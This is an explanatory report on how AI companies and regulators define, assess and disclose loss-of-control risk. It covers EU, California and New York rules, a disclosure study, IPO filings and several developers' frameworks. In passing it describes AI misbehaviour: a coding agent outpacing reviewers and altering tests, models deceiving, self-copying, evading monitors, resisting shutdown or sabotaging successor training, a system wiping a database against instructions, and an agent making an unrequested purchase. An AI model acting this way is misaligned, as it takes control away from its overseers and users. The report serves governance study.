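# How companies treat AI loss-of-control scenarios in risk workshops and governance

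## What is a loss-of-control scenario, and how does a company assess risk?

AI loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Some AI developers assess this risk alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of their products. Their staff meet to describe how it might happen, estimate how bad it would be, choose safeguards and sometimes rehearse a response. Companies seldom publish what happens in these meetings. The public evidence is mostly developers' descriptions of their own procedures in policy documents, with some journalism and reconstructions by outside researchers.

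*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a generic AI company from public documents and examines what could go wrong when it lets a coding agent work on the company's own systems. A coding agent is a model that writes software and runs commands by itself. The hypothetical company logs the agent's activity, requires approval for unusual commands and normally has a person review new code before adding it.

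In one scenario, the company's agent proposes more changes every week for a few months, while the number of reviewers stays the same. An automated monitor scores each work session for risk only after it ends, so the code may already be in use when a warning arrives. Some of the changes affect infrastructure, and some affect the tests that later changes must pass. An engineer eventually notices a problem and quickly stops the agent, but working out which changes to undo takes weeks because newer work depends on them. In the meantime, nobody can be sure how the company's systems will behave.

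The agent in this story need not be misaligned, or acting against the goals its developers or users intended. It is just faster than the people checking it. Whether this counts as the company losing control depends on the definition.

### Must the loss be permanent?

The broad definition above follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter describes loss of control as "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not people can regain that ability. It mentions irreversibility only in a list of features that contribute to making a risk "systemic". To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.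 If a firm lost control of a model for a few weeks and the effects stayed inside the firm, the incident would therefore fit the definition but probably not count as a systemic risk.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with input from more than 100 experts, uses a stricter definition. One or more systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The 2026 report's wording is looser because it includes cases where recovery is possible but extremely costly. Carlucci and colleagues cite the report as an example of a definition restricted to permanent, irrecoverable loss, but its text doesn't support so strict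 a reading.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. If recovery is extremely costly, someone needs a plan for containing the system and repairing the damage, but if it is impossible, only work done beforehand is useful.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control by a deadline rather than by permanence. Staff have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. A shutdown command that works but arrives an hour too late to prevent the harm does not meet that deadline. The coding-agent story qualifies if the harm at stake was serious. It almost certainly does not qualify under the international report's definition, because Bengio and colleagues had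 far more severe events in mind and explicitly set aside the unintended behaviour of present systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws, starts from the EU wording and adds specific acts. Loss of control includes evading a developer's or user's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Read literally, this would cover a single theft by a model, even if staff switched the model off a minute later.

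The deadline seems the most useful of these tests for a company's own planning. A risk team can measure how long it takes to notice a bad change and undo it, but nobody can tell in the first hour of an incident whether control will ever come back.

Some of the disagreement also disappears if loss of control comes in degrees. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale for this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They placed each one on the scale by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

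Stix and colleagues call the mildest degree Deviation, which covers harm that is limited and easy to contain. In their real-world examples, a coding system wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control, which includes 8 of the 12 scenarios, means great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may take extensive resources. The other 4 scenarios are Strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues would reserve the term "loss of control" for Bounded and Strict events.

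The scale is rougher than its two axes suggest. Apollo's team used the same estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so the chart has no place for a failure that does little economic damage but is very persistent. The failure in the coding-agent story might be one of these. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance, but a far smaller loss could put a small company out of business. Stix and colleagues concede that the boundaries are inexact and that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse failures, which is a good reason for a company to record them however it classifies them.

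### Existential risk and catastrophic risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) count the lasting disempowerment of humanity and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as examples. They also report that researchers disagree about whether losing control of an AI system is itself a harm. A minority say it is, but researchers more commonly treat it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm, much as failed brakes are dangerous before any crash.

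On the common view, loss of control and global catastrophe can each happen without the other. If the company in the story restores its code from backups and no customer notices, it has temporarily lost control of a system without affecting humanity's future. Gruetzemacher points out that even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. People could also cause a global disaster with an AI system that did exactly what they told it, for instance by using it to develop a biological weapon. The EU code lists that danger separately from loss of control.

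However, one proposed route leads from a small incident to a very large one. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how AI systems with wide access inside a major AI company might interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The feared result is "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". If this is right, the immediate financial loss from an incident is a poor measure of its importance. But the route is a hypothesis with several further steps, and a risk team would have to argue for each one.

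"Catastrophic" is a looser word than "existential", and the documents that use it are very far apart:

- OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI adds that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, gives as examples more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also includes intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.
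- Anthropic gives no number. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory thresholds in separate documents.

The MIT threshold is 20,000 times as high as OpenAI's for deaths but only 100 times as high for money. An accident that killed 2,000 people would be catastrophic by OpenAI's definition, but it would fall far below the MIT threshold for deaths and probably wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's threshold also applies to a single incident, while MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked how likely each of five levels of harm was from 2025 to 2030, which seems to allow harm from many small events to add up. Two companies could therefore both report a low catastrophic risk and mean very different things, so staff need to agree on a number, or at least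 a description, for "catastrophic" before they start rating scenarios.

### The risk cycle

Ordinary risk management is a loop in which staff identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how serious it is, decide whether that is acceptable, treat the risk if it is not, and monitor what happens next. The EU code sets out nearly the same steps for systemic risks, and providers that find the risks unacceptable add safeguards and start the assessment again. At a minimum, they must complete the full process before they put a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at set points, such as after a given amount of training computation, and watch for incidents.

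A risk workshop is a structured meeting in which staff identify, analyse or rank risks, and it belongs mainly to the early steps. Someone from engineering might raise the coding agent, someone from security might ask what it has access to, and the group might then compare it with other dangers. The risks they list are often too vague to analyse ("the agent goes out of control"). A threat model makes such a risk specific by describing one particular way in which the system could lead to harm. Here it would state which permissions the agent holds, which change it makes, why the monitor misses it and who suffers. The EU text calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

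Loss of control fits the usual risk routine least well at the analysis stage. The textbook method multiplies probability by loss, so a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million outage gives an expected loss of $1 million a year. That works when there are records of past outages. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the calculation breaks down for loss of control, because there is no established way to split the path to disaster into measurable steps, there have been no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. If one person guesses a probability of one in ten thousand and another guesses one in a million, their expected losses will differ by a factor of a hundred, with little evidence to show who is closer. OpenAI nevertheless reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of loss of control, though it calls most of its capability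 levels for that category exploratory.

In the evaluation step, the company compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, with a limit, preferably one it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company could treat it by narrowing the coding agent's permissions, speeding up monitoring, adding reviewers, or keeping the agent away from some systems.

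A tabletop exercise tests whether part of that treatment would work. Participants talk through their response to a fictional event as the organiser reveals it. The organiser might announce that the monitor has flagged a change, then that the backups contain the same fault. The participants have to say who may stop the agent, who needs to know and what happens to customers in the meantime. The exercise can reveal, for example, that two managers each thought the other had the authority to stop the agent, and the company then takes that problem back to the start of the loop as a new risk. It cannot show how probable the event is.

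A company tracks risks between assessments in a risk register, which lists recognised risks with their ratings, owners and planned responses. An entry for a loss-of-control scenario might read: "Internal coding agent makes changes faster than staff can reverse them; owner, head of infrastructure; residual risk, medium; reassess when the model changes." Without an owner and a set time for reassessment, people tend not to act on a workshop's conclusions.

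### Frontier developers, product makers and deployers

Some companies can act on more of this than others. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models and can retrain, restrict or withdraw them. There are few such companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under it. They also warned that the AI Act's threshold, a presumption that applies to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, might soon cover hundreds of models.

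A maker of specialised AI products, such as software for reading X-rays or screening loan applications, often builds on another company's model. It chooses what the product can do and which tools the product can use, but it may be unable to inspect or retrain that model. A deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank. It decides where the system runs, what the system may do without human approval, and whether staff can do the work by hand when they turn the system off.

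Those decisions matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues name three features of the setting that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system has access to, and what it has permission to do. A deployer controls much of all three. Although a retailer's risk team can do very little about human extinction, it can check whether its purchasing agent can place orders all night with nobody watching.

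A company can belong to more than one group. A frontier developer that lets a model write its internal software is also a deployer, and that software may include the tools for training and testing the next model.

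## How many companies publicly acknowledge such risks?

Very few large companies publicly acknowledge that an AI system might act against its developers' intentions. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found acknowledgements of misalignment from only two, Alphabet and IBM. Most of the team work at MIT FutureTech, which also ran the expert survey mentioned above.

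The study covers the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. To estimate figures for the whole top 1,000, the researchers gave each company in the random sample nine times the weight of a company in the top 100. They searched company websites, collected every company's annual report and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. The 539 documents they found include 223 annual reports, sustainability reports, AI policies and material for investors.

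A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. A keyword search found 7,085 passages, a language model (GPT-5.2) labelled each one with any of 24 risks from an MIT catalogue, and a person checked every pairing of company and risk. The team also compared the model with human coders on whether each of 500 passages acknowledged any risk at all. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between model and human ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while agreement between humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. These results are reassuring about the model but less so about the task, because the human coders quite often disagreed about whether a passage acknowledged a risk.

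Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks, compared with an estimated 1.1 for the top 1,000.

The table gives the results for ten of the risks. Its last column is the surveyed experts' estimate of how likely each risk is to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards.

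| Risk | Largest 100 companies | 13 general-purpose AI developers among them | Likelihood of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 85% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 62% | 50% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 69% | 44% |
| False information | 16% | 46% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 31% | 54% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 15% | 39% |
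| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | 50% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or self-copying, that could enable mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means racing to build or deploy AI in ways that compromise safety.

The percentages for developers are based on only 13 companies, so 15% is two companies and 85% is eleven. The 13 include Apple, Samsung and China Mobile as well as Alphabet and Meta, so the group is much broader than the frontier developers. The figure for misalignment in the top 1,000 is also uncertain. None of the 100 lower-ranked companies acknowledged it, which gives an estimate of 0.2%, but the confidence interval extends to 2.9%, or 29 companies.

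### What the acknowledgements look like

The MIT catalogue has no category called loss of control, but the scenarios from the previous section could fall under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency or multi-agent risks (failures that arise when AI systems interact). The study's examples show some companies in more than one of these categories. With each of those companies counted once, at most eight of the 100 largest companies acknowledged any of the four risks.

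Even the two companies that acknowledge misalignment, Alphabet and IBM, give little detail. The May 2024 version of Google's safety framework notes that protection against "systems acting adversarially against humans may require additional Framework components". This reads more like a note about unfinished work than a risk assessment. IBM's guide to AI agents lists more risks, including agents that apply learned goals inappropriately in new situations or use deception to reach a goal. Neither passage describes people trying and failing to stop a system.

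Two examples from other categories come closer. Alphabet's framework also describes a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself, which Saeri and colleagues filed under dangerous capabilities. Salesforce, which makes business software, warns that its AI might send emails that a sales manager has not reviewed or approved. That is a much smaller problem than a self-copying model, but as in the coding-agent story, the system acts before anyone has checked its work.

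Many companies that acknowledge the more commonly cited risks are describing what AI might do to the company. For example, PepsiCo's warning that attackers may use AI to create new malware counts under "weapons and cyberattacks", and Apple's concern about copyrighted material in AI training counts as "devaluation of human creativity". So the 35% figure for weapons and cyberattacks does not mean that a third of the world's largest companies are worried about AI weapons.

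### Do companies mention the worst risks?

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by how many companies acknowledged them and by how likely experts thought they were to cause severe or catastrophic harm. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, -1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. They left out AI welfare because of problems with the survey data. Across the remaining 23 risks, rho was -0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.54 to 0.28.

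With so few data points, the result is compatible with companies moderately favouring the milder risks or slightly favouring the more severe ones. It is evidence against a strong tendency to talk most about the worst dangers. The result was similar (-0.26) when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take cost-effective precautions.

The severity of misalignment is weaker evidence of neglect than the discussion in *Unmitigated?* suggests. Saeri and colleagues call misalignment and multi-agent risks "severe", but in their own figures these rank 14th and 21st of the 23 risks for severity. The experts gave misalignment almost the same likelihood of severe harm as discrimination (39.3% against 39.4%), yet companies in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination about twenty times as often, so severity can't explain the gap. Discrimination's long history in employment and lending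 law may explain some of it. Dangerous capabilities are stronger evidence of neglect, since they rank first for severity and only four of the 100 companies acknowledged them.

A mismatch is also to be expected if companies mostly disclose threats to themselves. The experts were judging harm to the world, whereas companies write annual reports for shareholders.

Differences between sectors fit this explanation fairly well. In the top 100, companies in the information sector (software, telecommunications and web services) acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks. Financial companies averaged 2.9, and a broad group that includes mining, food and heavy manufacturing averaged 0.6. More than half of the financial companies mentioned AI fraud, which already costs them money. But none of the 39 financial companies in the full sample mentioned misalignment, although the experts rated their sector "extremely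 vulnerable" to it.

Overall, top-100 companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

### How much does silence prove?

A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, perhaps because it fears criticism or wants to keep a competitive advantage. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk and only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk.

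A company can also disclose a risk without doing anything about it. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting in which companies disclosed strategically instead of changing their practices. The researchers had hoped to match each safeguard with the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

The search may also have missed relevant documents. The team emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The team also excluded model cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models, because it was studying corporate governance. This makes it easier to compare a developer with a bank, but developers are most likely to report tests for deception or sabotage in model cards, so excluding them probably lowers the count for misalignment.

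The most serious omission is OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded when the team drew its sample. Adding them would not have closed the gap between misalignment and discrimination. If all three had acknowledged misalignment, the share of general-purpose developers doing so would have risen from 2 of 13 to 5 of 16, or 31%, while the share acknowledging discrimination would still have been at least 69%.

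How much can be inferred from a company's silence therefore depends on the kind of company. A mining company that says nothing about misalignment may have no system to which the idea applies. Silence is harder to excuse from a company that trains general-purpose models, because the experts rated such developers' responsibility for addressing misalignment at 4.9 out of 5. Even then, staff may have discussed the scenario at length in private, and an outsider cannot distinguish that company from one that has never considered it.

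Saeri and colleagues propose reducing this uncertainty by asking every large company to report on a small common set of risks, plus others based on its sector and its role in AI. They also want companies to say which safeguard addresses which risk. The existing international scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, does not require this. Its May 2026 version asks about systemic risks, but a company could complete it without naming any AI risk it faces.

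Their precedent is climate reporting. After the UK made emissions reporting compulsory for listed companies, those companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a company can measure its emissions and show that it has reduced them, while loss of control has no comparable measure. A mandatory statement could also easily turn into standard legal wording.

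### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies have to describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) found that companies were increasingly disclosing AI risks in these filings, but mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns. This agrees with the MIT results. Companies tend to describe dangers to the public in a 10-K through their effects on the company, such as a lawsuit or a lost market. Both misalignment examples that Saeri and colleagues print come from other kinds of document.

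Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it files a prospectus on a form called an S-1, which includes a section on risk factors. Several AI developers began this process in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed in May, and the risk factors in its *S-1* (2026) take up about 38 pages. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, found a warning there about investigations into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had already happened. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, also describes frank disclosures about Grok's legal and regulatory problems.

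These harms are happening now, and regulators had already turned them into business risks. Some critics thought investors needed to hear more. According to the advocacy group Encode, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits sent investors a letter before the filing about "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO. Its risk factors were therefore not public at that stage.

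Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, is far more explicit about loss of control. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour in that work could weaken its systems or its training of later models, and that the models could end up "operating outside of our intended controls".

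Another of the warnings does not depend on misalignment. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models may work too fast for human reviewers to monitor what they do. This is almost exactly the coding-agent story, and Anthropic could experience it itself. Anthropic adds that models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist being shut down.

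If the MIT sample had included Anthropic, this document would have changed some of the emptiest rows in the table. Besides misalignment, it covers the risk that AI will concentrate power and wealth, which none of the 200 companies acknowledged. It also says that the commercial need for better models may conflict with safety practices, which comes close to acknowledging competitive dynamics.

Readers disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, and writes that no company in modern history has gone to such "existential extremes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer on AI risk, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly, in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger. Mills and Mowshowitz could both be right, since most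 of the risk section concerns other matters, such as computing contracts and a dispute with the Pentagon. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

The warnings that Nolan and Mills quote also don't include probabilities. The phrase "could pose" fits a one-in-a-million risk as well as the much higher estimates from people at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that another employee put the odds of extinction above 10%.

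A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to be thorough, because investors can sue it for leaving out an important risk. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that managers have dealt with them. Silence in an annual report is also weak evidence that managers have not dealt with a risk. In its most informative statement, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a developer cannot handle this risk in the usual way, by paying someone else to carry it.

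## What do laws and company frameworks require?

The rules on prospectuses exist to protect investors. Three newer sets of rules deal with harm to the public and mention loss of control by name: the EU code, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of them requires a company to hold a risk workshop, but the EU code requires much of the same work.

### The EU code

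Every company that signs the European Commission's code has to assess four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For other risks, such as threats to privacy, the company first decides whether they are systemic.

The signatory then develops scenarios for each risk, models how they could come about, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so one company might write two and another forty. An estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", so a company could meet the requirement while giving little information.

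The code's list of possible causes mostly covers things the model does, such as deceiving people, copying itself, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals or building other AI systems. The coding agent that outpaces its reviewers does none of these things. However, a separate list of risk sources includes the level of human oversight and the tools a model can use, so a thorough risk team would have reason to write that scenario too.

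The company must also define measurable tiers of risk for loss of control that refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now. In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. This is demanding because staff must commit to a forecast before the model exists.

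The code is unusually specific about who should handle risk. A company can satisfy its rules on responsibility by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and making the executives who run research and products responsible for managing it. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, then monitors the process and conducts risk assessments. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the process is adequate. Under this arrangement, the executive who assesses a loss-of-control scenario is not responsible for the product launch it might delay. The code also suggests ways to gather information, including expert panels and interviews with members of the public, which are the closest it comes to describing a workshop.

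Most of the results go to the regulator, not the public. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework within five working days of its approval. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In that report, the company describes the results of the risk modelling, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and states what would make that explanation fail. The company publishes only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never see the scenarios.

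Whether a company must report an incident depends on the harm that occurred, and losing control of a model does not by itself require a report. If a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report after learning of the model's involvement. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A model that copies its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of secure storage falls under the five-day rule. A company that spent weeks undoing a coding agent's changes, but avoided serious harm, would probably have had a "near miss". It might have to reassess its framework or update its report on the model, but would have no deadline for reporting the event.

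### California and New York

SB 53 includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

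OpenAI's framework, which is also its compliance document for this law, mentions "fatalities" but not serious injuries in its threshold. The company introduces the figure as an example of severe harm, so the omission may only be loose drafting. But staff who rate scenarios by OpenAI's wording could miss one that the law covers, such as an accident that injures 200 people and kills nobody.

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and respond to incidents, but it does not require them to write scenarios. Developers must follow their frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. This gives their promises some legal force, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

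The most relevant part of SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. There should now be regular written evidence that these developers have considered some version of the coding-agent problem, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

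SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that uses deception to defeat their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. This does not apply if the deception occurs in a test designed to produce it. Of all the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to a duty to report early warnings.

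New York uses almost the same definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, which can start as soon as staff know facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Wiley also summarises the law as covering evasion of control only when it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the bill attaches that condition to deception, not evasion.

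| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None, though small firms have lighter duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Loss-of-control scenarios | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Public documents | Summaries, where necessary | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model |
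| Confidential documents | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Summaries of internal-use assessments |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Beyond that, a company working in all three places has to prepare for different reporting deadlines. A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find out whether its staff know which deadline an incident triggers.

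### OpenAI's three tiers

The laws leave companies to decide what level of capability is dangerous. OpenAI's governance framework has the same four risk categories as the EU code, and the crimes in its definition of loss of control match those in California's law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy on severe risks, instead tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it said that the older policy "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore seems to have included loss of control as a separate category in the governance framework largely because of the law.

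OpenAI divides that category into three tiers, which combine how well a model works alone with how well it can hide what it is doing:

- A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It can behave deceptively in narrow situations when someone prompts it to.
- A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex projects. It can reliably escape detection by a range of tests, and could hide flaws in software that an expert reviewer would miss.
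- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and says they may change substantially, except with regard to the risks of AI self-improvement. This exception is a little puzzling because no tier directly describes self-improvement.

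The tiers have two problems for a risk team. First, they assume that working ability and stealth rise together, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to classify a model that is an expert programmer but a poor deceiver, as the coding agent from the first section could be. Second, Tier 3 depends partly on the monitors, so the same model could move up a tier if a company replaced a good monitor with a bad one. By definition, the company's tests would also have trouble confirming that a model had reached Tier 3. It is hard to see how this satisfies the EU requirement that tiers be measurable.

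The framework says that OpenAI uses "structured processes" to develop risk scenarios and threat models, but it does not include the scenarios or the dates by which OpenAI expects its models to reach the next tier. Those dates may be in the full version that goes to the AI Office.

According to OpenAI's account of its incident plan, reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident, rate its severity, notify the right teams, contain the problem and look for its cause. They check separately whether the law requires a report. This order makes sense for loss of control because a company may need to stop a model long before it knows whether the event meets a legal definition.

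### Anthropic's threshold

On loss of control, Anthropic instead considers how much the company depends on the system. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, sets a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. It must then be plausible that the system could carry out the kind of sabotage described earlier, which makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

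A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if staff gave it more access. This makes the threshold more useful than OpenAI's tiers for a company's own planning, because it shows why a manager who lets an agent edit the code that trains future models is making a decision about risk. But "highly relied on" and "moderate capacity" are no easier to measure than OpenAI's terms.

In the policy, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports. As a standard for the whole industry, the policy recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument might be simple, for instance that the model isn't capable enough. Later it would probably need evidence from several sources, including limits on the model's access, code review, monitoring, and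 tests of whether the model tends to deceive people.

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on misalignment but does not guarantee it. It promises less for a harder threshold, AI that can automate the work of large research teams. For AI at that level, it recommends that developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence people use to judge them. It lists many plans for reaching that threshold safely, including logging all critical AI development work, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

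This is a real change from the first version of the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research.

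The argument has some force, but any developer could use it, including a careless one. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it had, or was about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would require a strong argument that the risk was contained and would delay development as needed. This condition is strict, and a company in a close race might never meet it. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing.

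The version history also shows that misalignment now has its own threshold. Under the previous policy, Anthropic had to make a formal case about misalignment only after a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed that threshold, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed it.

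### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind, by contrast, treats the two subjects together. In September 2025, it extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under that version, the company looked for a basic level of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to undermine human control. It called these levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The EU code requires companies that follow it to set such criteria for loss of control.

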